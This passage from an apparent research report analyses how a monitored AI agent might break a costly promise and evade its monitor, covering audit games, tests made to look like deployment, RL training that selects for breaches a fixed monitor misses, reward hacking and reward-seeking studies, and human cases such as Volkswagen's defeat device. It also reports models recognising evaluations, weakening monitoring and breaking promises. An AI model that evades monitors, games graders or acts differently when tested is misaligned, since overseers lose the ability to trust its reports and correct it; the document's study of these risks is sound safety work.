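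Committing to audit rates also restores the value of penalties. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that audits benefit claims at rates it commits to. It proves that heavier penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the agency, even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. To deter false claims, the agency has to audit more often when the benefit is larger relative to the penalty. B could similarly inspect just over 10% of A's records on quiet days and just over 50% when a published measure of demand is high.

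Das and colleagues also find that audit rates that respond to incoming claims do no better than rates fixed beforehand. But they assume that no single claimant affects the overall pattern of claims, and that assumption fails if A is the only agent that B watches.

If B has a fixed number of inspections and A can count them, A can safely break its promise once B has used them all. Suppose B can inspect only once in two days, and A gives up 50 each day it keeps the promise. In von Stengel's solution, B inspects on the first day with a probability of one third and otherwise waits for the second. If B commits to this, A complies on the first day. One time in three, A then sees that B has used its inspection, and breaks the promise on the second day. If A couldn't tell whether B had already inspected, an equal chance of an inspection on each day would be enough to ensure that A gained nothing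 from a breach.

Von Stengel shows that in this game, B's best schedule doesn't depend on how many breaches B has already missed, so B can follow it without knowing that number.

### Learning from past breaches

B might hope to inspect less by using past breaches to decide where to look. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) describes how New York City did this for illegally divided apartments. Inspectors had found conditions bad enough to order people out in only 13% of the cases they thought most urgent. After analysts combined data from across the city, the figure rose above 70%.

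In the model, risk switches at random between high and low, and agents get opportunities to offend only when it is high. The principal monitoring them can't observe the risk. Catching an offense proves that the risk is high, and finding none while monitoring suggests that it is low. An agent offends if it expects the level of monitoring to be below its gain divided by the penalty, which is again c/F.

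Che and colleagues first consider a principal who monitors only when the likely harm at that moment exceeds the cost of monitoring. In the long run, this principal loses exactly as much as one who ignores the data. The data would save money by showing when risk was low enough to stop monitoring, but the principal learns only while monitoring, so its estimate of the risk never falls below the point where monitoring is just worth its cost. The principal can also miss a return to high risk wherever it has stopped monitoring.

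In one illustration, risk is high half the time, high-risk periods bring four opportunities to offend per week, and a week of full monitoring is as bad for the principal as 1.5 missed offenses. If the principal ignores the data, agents take 75% of their opportunities, because the expected 1.5 offenses per week (0.5 × 4 × 0.75) are then just enough to justify full monitoring. A heavier penalty doesn't change the 75%, since the principal responds by monitoring less.

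A principal who also values what it learns from checking keeps checking when the risk seems low. Agents expect this and offend less often, and a heavier penalty then reduces offenses further. The principal's interest in learning has some of the same effect as announcing a commitment to check.

This advantage disappears if agents see the same record of detections as the principal. A may see that record, because it learns of every flag when it forfeits its bond. B could keep some of its advantage by collecting forfeited bonds once a quarter without saying which breaches it had caught. Che and colleagues also assume a large population in which each agent rarely gets an opportunity, so no agent considers how its offense will affect later monitoring. A would consider this because it deals with B every day.

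B has one advantage in its own records of when its jobs finished. Che and colleagues show that reports that arrive without monitoring, such as victims' complaints, can make data useful even to the principal who considers only the present, and B's records could serve the same purpose.

### Tests that look like real work

Inspections find breaches after they have done harm. B could also stage situations in which A has a reason to break its promise, provided A can't tell them from real ones. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can't punish an AI or restrict what it does once deployed. The principal gives the AI N tests that look identical to the real task, resets its memory after each, and deploys it only if it behaved well every time.

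A misaligned AI in this model gains R if it behaves badly once deployed and loses 1 if it behaves well. If the principal doesn't deploy it, it gets nothing. Since it can't tell one occasion from another, it behaves well with the same probability, p, on all of them. Its average payoff is

pᴺ × (R(1 − p) − p),

which is highest when p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). If R is 1 and there is one test, the AI behaves well a quarter of the time and so has a 25% chance of passing. With ten tests, it behaves well 45% of the time, but it passes all ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. It could pass by always behaving well, but then it would have to behave well after deployment too, which it likes less than not being deployed.

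The tests therefore help the principal screen out misaligned systems. They also discipline any that get through, because an AI that can't tell when it has been deployed sometimes behaves well in deployment too. Screening works even if the principal can't commit to a testing policy in advance, but the principal must commit to one to get the full benefit of discipline.

If the AI remembers earlier tests, the principal can draw the number of tests at random instead. This works only if the principal can commit to the number drawn. After the longest possible run of tests, the AI knows the next task is real and misbehaves. A principal who foresees this will deploy the AI at that point only if they were willing to deploy it without any tests.

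Chen and colleagues also let the AI receive hints about whether a task is real. With enough tests, screening still works if every hint the AI might get has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. That condition may be hard to meet, because Barez and colleagues warn that models can sometimes recognize an evaluation.

On the cluster, A has a bond to lose, so B needs fewer tests than a principal who can't punish. Suppose B stages one in four surges in demand and always detects a breach in a staged surge. Such a breach saves A nothing and costs it 100. If A can't tell which surges are real, it will keep its promise at any cost up to about 72, even though it can still hide breaches from the monitor during real surges. If A can tell which surges are real, that limit drops back to 32, and A can evade the monitor in those while keeping a perfect record in the staged ones.

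## What happens to a fixed monitor while the policy keeps training?

Once A is at work, it has few chances to learn where B's monitor fails. But A's owner may keep training it, which gives it many more. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If some of A's attempts happen to break the promise in ways the monitor misses, and those attempts get higher rewards, training makes them more common, even if neither A nor anyone else intends it.

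### Ten steps of training

Suppose A's owner trains it on its earnings at a time when keeping the promise costs 50. At the start, A keeps the promise in 90% of its attempts, for a reward of 0. In 9% it breaks the promise and the monitor flags the breach, for a reward of 50 − 100 = −50. In the remaining 1% it breaks the promise and the monitor misses it, for a reward of 50. Each training step multiplies every share by

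exp(0.01 × reward)

and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

| Training steps | Promise kept | Flagged breaches | Unflagged breaches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 94% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 55% |
| 5 | 87% | 0.7% | 12% | 6% |
| 10 | 38% | 0.03% | 62% | 0.04% |

After ten steps, about 62% of A's attempts are unflagged breaches, and the monitor flags almost nothing. The monitor is fixed, meaning nobody updates it while the policy changes, and it would still catch 90% of the breaches A made at the start. Its recall fell because A's breaches changed to kinds it misses.

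Training makes A more honest for the first two steps. Breaches drop from 10% of attempts to about 6%, because flagged breaches decline faster than unflagged ones increase. After that, breaches rise while flags keep falling, so B's records show steady improvement through step ten.

If keeping the promise costs only 10, an unflagged breach earns 10 and a flagged one loses 90. The share of unflagged breaches reaches only about 3% after ten steps, but it keeps growing and overtakes the share of kept promises at about step 45, compared with step nine when the cost is 50.

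The owner could instead leave the monitor's verdict out of the reward by not deducting forfeited bonds. Every breach then earns 50. After ten steps, about 94% of A's attempts are breaches, but recall stays at 90% because flagged and unflagged breaches have grown at the same rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves more generally that, under a multiplicative update like this one, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs stays the same if they earn the same reward. B would almost certainly notice the problem, because the monitor would flag about 85% of A's attempts.

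### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that relates natural selection to the change in a trait's average level between parents and offspring. Deriving it requires little more than the definition of an average. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes a model in training.

Let p be the share of some output before a training step and p′ its share afterwards. The ratio w = p′/p is the factor by which training makes that output more or less common. Let s be the amount of a trait that the output has, for instance 1 if it is an unflagged breach and 0 if it is anything else. The average level of the trait before the step is E[s], where E means an average weighted by the old shares. To get the average afterwards, we can keep the old weights and multiply by w, which gives E[ws′], where s′ is the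 output's score after the step. The change in the average is therefore

ΔT = E[ws′] − E[s].

Writing s′ as s + Δs gives

ΔT = E[ws] − E[s] + E[wΔs].

The new shares add up to one, so E[w] = 1, and E[s] is the same as E[w]E[s]. That makes the first two terms a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the outputs that training makes more common also tend to have more of the trait. The last term, called transmission, covers changes in the score of the same output. With a fixed monitor, a record of an unflagged breach stays unflagged whichever version of A produced it, so Δs is zero and only the selection term remains. If B updates the monitor, the same record can change from unflagged to flagged, which the transmission term includes.

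In the first step of the example, w is 1.70 for an unflagged breach. The covariance is 1% × 1.70 − 1%, or 0.7 percentage points, so the share of unflagged breaches rises from 1% to 1.7%. The calculation does not depend on what A wants or what it knows about the monitor.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the same effect in training, in which a trait spreads or fades even though the reward doesn't target it.

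The first experiment used a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no action had it.

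They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. They used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain option. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They also ran a version without hints.

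The experiment measured sycophancy by asking 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checking whether the model's answer followed the hint. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the other runs, changing the hint had almost no effect. Following a hint had usually coincided with being correct, which was enough for training to reinforce it. The change that the Price equation attributed to selection differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on a scale where 1 means following every hint.

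A third experiment tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

The Price equation holds by definition, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The experiments show that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples. The equation explains a change only after it has happened, and Soubki and colleagues note that forecasting a whole run would take further assumptions about how the policy evolves. The sycophancy result doesn't depend on the equation and is more worrying, because the model learned to follow bad advice even though the reward was correct.

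Hitchhiking can also weaken a monitor whose verdicts don't affect the reward. Recall stayed at 90% in that version of the example only because flagged and unflagged breaches earned the same reward. Suppose the monitor works worst when the cluster is busy, which is also when a breach saves A the most, so unflagged breaches earn 60 and flagged ones earn 50. Recall then falls to 77% after ten steps and 55% after twenty.

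### How fast a blind spot spreads

Biologists describe selection over time with the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is the share of some behavior, f is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. In training, reward takes the place of fitness. Dividing by x shows that the logarithm of the share grows at the rate f − f̄, a form that *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses to connect population biology with learning. The ten steps on the cluster are a version of this in discrete time. The logarithm of the ratio of unflagged breaches to kept promises starts at −4.5 and rises by 0.5 per step, so it reaches zero after nine steps.

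In real training, a policy learns only from behavior that actually turns up in its attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes this into account. The company trained Beam, a language model with about 500 billion parameters, and wanted to predict which habits reinforcement learning would strengthen. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction π of attempts, and its rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Relative to the average, the behavior then scores g(1 − π) and the alternatives score −gπ. Each gains weight in proportion to how often it appears times how well it scores, so the behavior gains π × g(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount. The logarithm of the behavior's odds, L, therefore changes at the rate

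dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π),

where κη is a single constant for how fast the training recipe learns. Behaviors with a positive g spread, those with a negative g fade, and those with a g near zero stay about as common as they were.

Rare behaviors spread slowly because of the factor π(1 − π). If g stays the same, a behavior that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. Starting from 0.1% takes about nine times as long as starting from 1%. In a short training run, the policy may therefore never learn to exploit a blind spot that it seldom encounters.

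Reflection AI fitted the constant on one completed run and took its other measurements before training began. A related equation predicted how much the reward's components would rise across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best results the starting model could reach in several tries. The equation for behaviors also predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink when the reward function changed, and the company used it to remove habits such as unnecessary formatting. A grader could detect all of these misbehaviors, so the test doesn't cover a breach that spreads because the grader misses it.

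Other researchers have developed similar models. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation with random noise from the update rule for language models. *SimHack* (2026) simulates training by tracking the shares of correct, cheating and other behavior on each prompt, much like the table for A.

The noise matters most for rare behavior. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models in a synthetic world learned a new action only if it succeeded at least once in enough groups of attempts. Well above that threshold the models adopted the action everywhere, well below it they kept their old behavior, and near it chance decided the outcome. Larger runs produce more of these rare successes. Beam's training campaign generated more than 100 million attempts, so a kind of breach that occurred once in a million attempts would have appeared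 about 100 times. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because the fit from the small models doesn't carry over to other model sizes.

### Why the effective sanction stops protecting the promise

If A evades deliberately, it does so only when the temptation to break its promise exceeds the effective sanction of 32, most of which is the effort of hiding. When training produces the evasion, A doesn't make that effort. It forfeits the bond thousands of times in training, where the only consequence is a low score, and the search for unflagged breaches is over by the time its owner deploys it. Any temptation above zero, including the original 10, is then enough for these breaches to spread, and a larger temptation makes them spread faster.

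The threshold partly returns if A uses up resources each time it hides a breach. Suppose each unflagged breach takes machine time worth 22. When keeping the commitment costs A 10, an unflagged breach earns 10 − 22 = −12, so training discourages it. When keeping the commitment costs 50, the breach still earns 28, so training makes it more common. While the policy is training, B therefore gains more from a monitor whose blind spots take a lot of resources to exploit than from one whose blind spots are only hard to find.

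The two forms of evasion also respond differently if the cost falls back to 10. An agent A that evades deliberately will recalculate and start keeping its promise. A policy that acquired the habit in training may go on breaking the promise in most cases, even though it now gains little, until further training changes it. B might not be able to tell which of the two it faces. OpenAI met the same ambiguity in October 2026 with agents that had weakened its monitoring.

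### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. B's monitor measured breaches well as long as nothing selected for behavior it missed.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this for language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used one model as the true judge, trained a second to imitate it, and optimized a policy to score well on the imitation. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. A's training follows the same pattern, with two steps of real improvement before breaches start to rise.

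In more recent work, researchers plant the flaw on purpose so that they know what to look for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a grader with a known bias, such as favoring answers that praise themselves. After a certain point in training, the biased grader's scores kept climbing while scores without the bias stalled or fell. That point varied widely between biases. In two of the settings, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because the behavior was too rare for training to find, as we would expect from Reflection AI's equation.

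The newest models cheat less on tests of this tendency. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in how their work was scored. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while models from several other developers reached double figures. These rates are low for a finished model, but they are less reassuring for one about to train further under a flawed grader, because A's unflagged breaches grew to 62% from 1%, which is close to Astra's rate.

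### Policies that learn what the grader wants

So far A has learned separate habits, each tied to a particular gap in the monitor. Training might also produce a policy that works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and counts a monitor in deployment as a grader. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking policy and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

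To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader. The researchers did this at several points in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training.

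One of their tests comes close to A's situation. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less.

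vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Continued training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo and o3 differ in so many ways that the failed replication doesn't tell us which part of o3's training was responsible.

One candidate is variety in training, which the blog post *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy model, makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a policy trains for 1,000 steps spread evenly over 100 tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets reinforced in at most 10 steps, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can get reinforced in all 1,000.

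The toy model rests on strong assumptions, as its author acknowledges. Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task. A reader of the post also doubted that reward-seeking is easier to learn, since motives closer to the task may bring the best strategies to mind more readily. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments testable. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common.

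Reward-seeking can also be limited to certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (August 2026), who trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks. On other tasks it behaved about as well as the ordinary model, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A promise backed by a monitor and a bond looks a lot like a graded task, so B could encounter the worse behavior even if A's other users never do.

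Whether A evades the monitor out of habit or to seek reward matters to B when the monitor changes. An A with a learned habit has to train again before it can evade the new monitor, while a reward-seeking A can evade it as soon as it learns, or guesses, what the new monitor misses.

### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

The most direct remedy is to train A without using the monitor's verdicts. In the example, this kept the monitor's recall at 90% but let breaches rise to 94% of attempts, so B still learns of most breaches but the remedy doesn't prevent them. Somebody still has to respond to the flags, for instance by changing the tasks that reward breaches.

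The bond makes this remedy awkward. Each flag costs A 100, so an owner who trains A on its earnings unintentionally includes the monitor's verdict in the reward. The same penalty that deters a deliberate agent then selects for unflagged breaches. The owner could train A on its earnings before forfeited bonds are deducted, but every breach would then count as pure profit. B doesn't control A's training, so it can't insist on either method unless the promise covers how the owner trains A.

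Reflection AI used two checks for cheating when it trained Beam, but only one affected the reward. A judge model examined finished code that had passed its tests, and code it considered cheating earned nothing for correctness. The company also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs of an intention to cheat, but didn't train on what it found. Researchers have seen models respond to a monitor's penalty during training by hiding the penalized behavior instead of stopping it, which is a reason to keep at least one source of evidence out of the reward.

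B could also keep a second monitor whose verdicts never affect A's earnings. If it caught half the breaches that the original monitor misses, after ten training steps it would flag about 31% of A's attempts while the original flagged almost none, and the disagreement would alert B. This works only if the two monitors miss different breaches, and two classifiers trained on the same labeled records may well miss the same ones.

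Some evidence also favors putting verdicts into the reward. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports that the company Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to look at the answers almost every time. Goodfire then added a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which it reports sharply reduces cheating. The models were about 1/300 the size of the most capable systems. Soubki and colleagues similarly suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which works to the extent that the scoring function recognizes the trait.

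Whether a fixed monitor can safely serve as a penalty depends heavily on how a rare behavior spreads during training. Suppose a monitor misses only 0.1% of A's initial breaches, so that unflagged breaches make up 0.01% of its attempts instead of 1%. In the simple model, unflagged breaches then overtake kept promises after 18 steps instead of nine, so missing a hundredth as many breaches only doubles the time. By Reflection AI's equation, unflagged breaches would take roughly 90 times as long to reach half of all attempts. If that equation is closer to the truth, a very accurate monitor can safely serve as a penalty for a limited run, but if the simple model is closer, no realistic accuracy would delay unflagged breaches for long.

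### Retesting and updating the monitor

B has to retest the monitor on the current policy's behavior. Rerunning it on the labeled records from the original test would give 90% recall again, since neither the monitor nor those records have changed. B needs to inspect a random sample of recent records that the monitor did not flag. After two training steps, about 3% of those are breaches, so a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. After ten steps, a sample of five would almost certainly include at least one.

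The retest is needed even when the policy performs its task well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in its four test environments learned hidden shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the model had learned them, which is a reason to test early. Inspection finds only the breaches that the inspector can recognize, so an inspector who shares the monitor's blind spot will approve the same records.

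Once B has found the missed breaches, it can retrain the monitor on them, but waiting makes this less effective. Suppose B waits until step ten, and the updated monitor catches 90% of the breaches A is then making. A now breaks its promise in 62% of attempts, so unflagged breaches make up 6% of all attempts, compared with 1% originally. They outnumber kept promises again in fewer than four steps. If B had instead restored recall to 90% every two steps from the start, breaches would have fallen below 1% of attempts by step ten.

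When keeping the promise costs 50, breaches decline as long as B updates the monitor at least every four steps. At a cost of 70, B has to update it at least every two steps, while at the original cost of 10, every 23 steps is enough. These intervals depend on the invented learning rate, but whatever the rate, B has to update the monitor more often when the promise costs A more. Each updated monitor also has to catch 90% of A's current breaches, including those the previous version missed, so B must keep finding and labeling new breaches.

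Reflection AI did something like this during Beam's training, updating the judge's criteria as the model discovered new ways to cheat. It also had to repair a grader for factual questions, which sorted answers into five grades based partly on how confident they were. The grader inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit that. The company switched to three grades and tightened the grader's instructions. In both cases, its staff could read the model's attempts and recognize what was going wrong, but this becomes harder as the work gets more complicated.

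### Developers who act on the flags

The monitor's verdicts can influence a policy even when they aren't part of its reward. If A's owner trains ten versions of A and deploys the one with the fewest flags, the owner selects for behavior that the monitor doesn't flag. The flag count doesn't distinguish a version that keeps its promises from one whose breaches fall in the monitor's blind spot. The owner also selects for unflagged behavior by discarding flagged records before the next round of training, or by returning to an earlier version whenever flags increase.

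*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrates the problem through the example of a developer who can detect only one of the ways its models cheat. The developer ranks models by their visible score minus twice the rate of detected cheating. Among models not trained with the paper's own method, the top-ranked one had been penalized for detected cheating during training, but it actually cheated on 28% of its attempts.

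Using the monitor's verdicts to choose among finished versions exerts less selection pressure than training on those verdicts. By the Price equation, picking one version out of ten can make a trait at most ten times as common as it was among the ten, because relative fitness, w, can't exceed ten. In the worked example, ten training steps multiplied the ratio of unflagged breaches to kept promises by 148. But if the owner chooses this way for every new release and the monitor stays fixed, the effects accumulate.

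B could avoid this by withholding some of its inspection results from A's owner, since the owner can't select on results it never sees. But then the owner can't use them to correct A either. B might instead reveal that A failed but not which breaches it found, so that the owner has to look for the cause rather than train away the particular cases. The owner could still select on a pass or a fail, so B would need to draw new records for each inspection and limit how often the owner can ask for a result.

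## What have committed parties done when honoring became costly?

The models of evasion predict that a party will start hiding its breaches once keeping its word is worse for it than the effective sanction. Governments and companies faced that choice long before AI agents did, and some left records detailed enough to compare with the prediction. Experiments on promises between AI agents began to produce comparable numbers only in 2026.

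### Governments under the deficit rules

In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, the members of the European Union agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debt below 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a penalty for euro countries that kept running excessive deficits. They might have to deposit up to 0.5% of their GDP a year, and the deposit could turn into a fine. To monitor compliance, the EU relied on each government to compile its own accounts and on Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to check them.

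A low deficit is easy to keep in a boom. In a recession, tax revenue falls and spending on the unemployed rises, so to keep the deficit low a government has to cut spending or raise taxes when its voters can least afford it. Growth slowed across much of the EU after 2000, which made the promise harder to keep.

The deficit should explain most of the change in a country's debt. Suppose a government reports a deficit of 2.9% of GDP but its debt grows by 4.1% of GDP. Economists call the remaining 1.2% a stock-flow adjustment. Some adjustments are innocent, such as the increase in debt when a country has borrowed in dollars and its own currency falls. Others are disguised spending, as a government might give money to a state-owned company that will never repay it and record the payment as an investment.

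Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested whether governments were using these adjustments to hide deficits. They found that under the Pact, governments tended to substitute stock-flow adjustments for reported deficits, especially for the part of the deficit caused by the business cycle, which is the hardest to remove in a recession. That fits the prediction that evasion grows with temptation. The statistical pattern can't show that any particular adjustment was a trick, but it doesn't depend on selecting governments that had already been caught.

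A few governments reported incorrect deficit figures. Greece first reported a 2003 deficit of 1.7% of GDP, but the figure rose to 4.6% after a review in 2004.

France and Germany broke the 3% limit openly. In November 2003 the EU's finance ministers suspended the procedure against both countries, and in 2005 the members loosened the Pact. A country that expects no sanction has little reason to hide a breach. Under the same promise and the same monitor, some countries evaded, while others broke the limit openly and then renegotiated the Pact. Differences in their influence over the enforcer probably explain much of this.

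### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to certify that the car meets the government's emission limits. In the mid-2000s, Volkswagen planned to sell many diesel cars there while the limit on nitrogen oxides was becoming much stricter. According to the US Department of Justice's account of the company's 2017 guilty plea, supervisors realized they could not design an engine that met the new limit and still attracted enough customers. They decided to use software that recognized official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

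The monitor was a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The test was fixed, and every manufacturer knew exactly what it would measure and under what conditions. It would have detected an engine that always polluted too much, but not one that did so only on the road.

Running cleanly also put more stress on the exhaust system. When parts began to fail, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving. They responded by making the software better at distinguishing tests from road use, so the added strain of complying led directly to more careful evasion.

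Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments. They tested two Volkswagens, one of which emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults when regulators asked, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator still found high emissions in the updated cars, and regulators then withheld approval for the next year's models. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software, and the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in its 2017 plea agreement.

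Agent A meant its promise and later found it costly to keep, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had the software ready before the company certified the cars, so the certificates were false from the beginning. Volkswagen's later years are a closer match to A's situation, because by then the company had a business that depended on the certificates, and repairing the cars honestly would have cost much more than designing them honestly in the first place.

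### Arthur Andersen's files

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In June 2001 it settled a case over its audits of another client, Waste Management, by paying $7 million and accepting a court order not to break the securities laws again. An auditor also has a standing duty to the investors who rely on its work, and its files let others check whether it has met that duty.

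Keeping those files posed almost no risk to Andersen until Enron began to collapse. In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became likely. Every memo in the files might now help an investigator or somebody suing Andersen. One of Andersen's lawyers reminded its Enron team of the firm's document policy, which covered both what to keep and what to throw away. The team then began destroying paper and deleting electronic files on a large scale. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen.

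A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

The ruling came too late to save the firm, but it shows how hard this kind of evasion can be to classify. It is normal to throw away old drafts, and a missing draft doesn't reveal whether someone shredded it because the policy required it or because the SEC was coming. Andersen is also an example of evasion that began after the conduct it hid. The audits were already finished, but leaving evidence of them for others to read had become riskier.

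### What carries over to an AI agent

In the first two of these cases, the parties evaded the monitor in ways it did not measure. Governments moved spending into categories that the deficit figure left out, and Volkswagen's cars polluted more when they were not being tested in the laboratory. This kind of evasion does not depend on human psychology. An agent that responds to payoffs, or a training process that rewards behavior the monitor does not flag, would tend to produce the same result.

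The evidence that exposed these parties also came from outside the measure they were managing. Debt figures showed what the deficit left out, and road tests did the same for laboratory tests. B's own job records could serve the same purpose on the cluster.

Other features carry over less well. Volkswagen's engineers could read the test procedure, but A's monitor is a learned classifier, so A would have to find its blind spots, which even its builders may not know. A needs no accomplices, whereas Volkswagen needed many people to keep a secret for years. However, A's owner or B may have a complete log of what A did. The people in these cases also feared prison and disgrace, and it is unclear whether anything in a trained policy works the same way.

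Volkswagen and Andersen are famous because they failed, so their cases don't show how often companies in their position keep a costly promise or get away with breaking one. Von Hagen and Wolff's estimates are better evidence of how common evasion is because they also cover honest governments, but they come from a setting where the monitor applied written accounting rules.

### Promises before a game

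*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep their promises when they could gain by breaking them. The study used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and six standard games from economics. In each game, every player announces an action and then privately chooses what to do. Players can break their announcements without penalty.

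The public goods game is the easiest to follow. Each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. In a group of three, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to them. Someone who has promised all five tokens can gain 2.5 tokens by contributing nothing, which leaves the others with less.

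The researchers worked through the possible combinations of announcements in groups of three, four and five players. They asked each model five times what it would do in each situation and used its most common answer. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That average understates how readily some models broke promises for gain, because it includes many promises that nobody could gain by breaking. In the public goods game, a player can promise to contribute zero to five tokens, and can gain by breaking any promise except zero. An agent that always kept all its tokens would therefore break five promises in six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke 83%, in groups of every size. In another game, diners split a restaurant bill equally and can gain by ordering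 the expensive dish after promising to order the cheap one. An agent that always ordered the expensive dish would break half its promises, and GPT-5 broke half. GPT-5 seems to have ignored its promises in these two games.

Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game, perhaps because it was more faithful, or perhaps just because it was worse at spotting a profit. In a game where players could often save themselves effort without hurting anyone, it missed more than 90% of those chances.

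The models broke promises less often when doing so hurt the group. Shi and colleagues sorted breaches by their effect on the player and on a measure of the group's welfare. The models broke their promises in 73% of the cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38% of the cases where they could gain at its expense. These cases came from different games, so harm may not explain the whole difference. On the cluster, an open breach leaves A and B worse off in total when keeping the promise costs 50, but better off when it costs 70. As the cost rises, a model that weighs the total might therefore have less reason to keep the promise as well as more to gain by breaking it.

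The games also provide a rough test of whether a larger temptation leads to more broken promises. In the public goods game, the gain from withholding five promised tokens rises from 2.5 in a group of three to 3.5 in a group of five. Averaged across the nine models, the share of broken promises went from 56% to 54%, which shows no sign of an effect. But the gain grew only slightly, and with no sanction, even the smaller gain was enough to make breaking a promise worthwhile. Several models were already breaking every promise they could gain by breaking.

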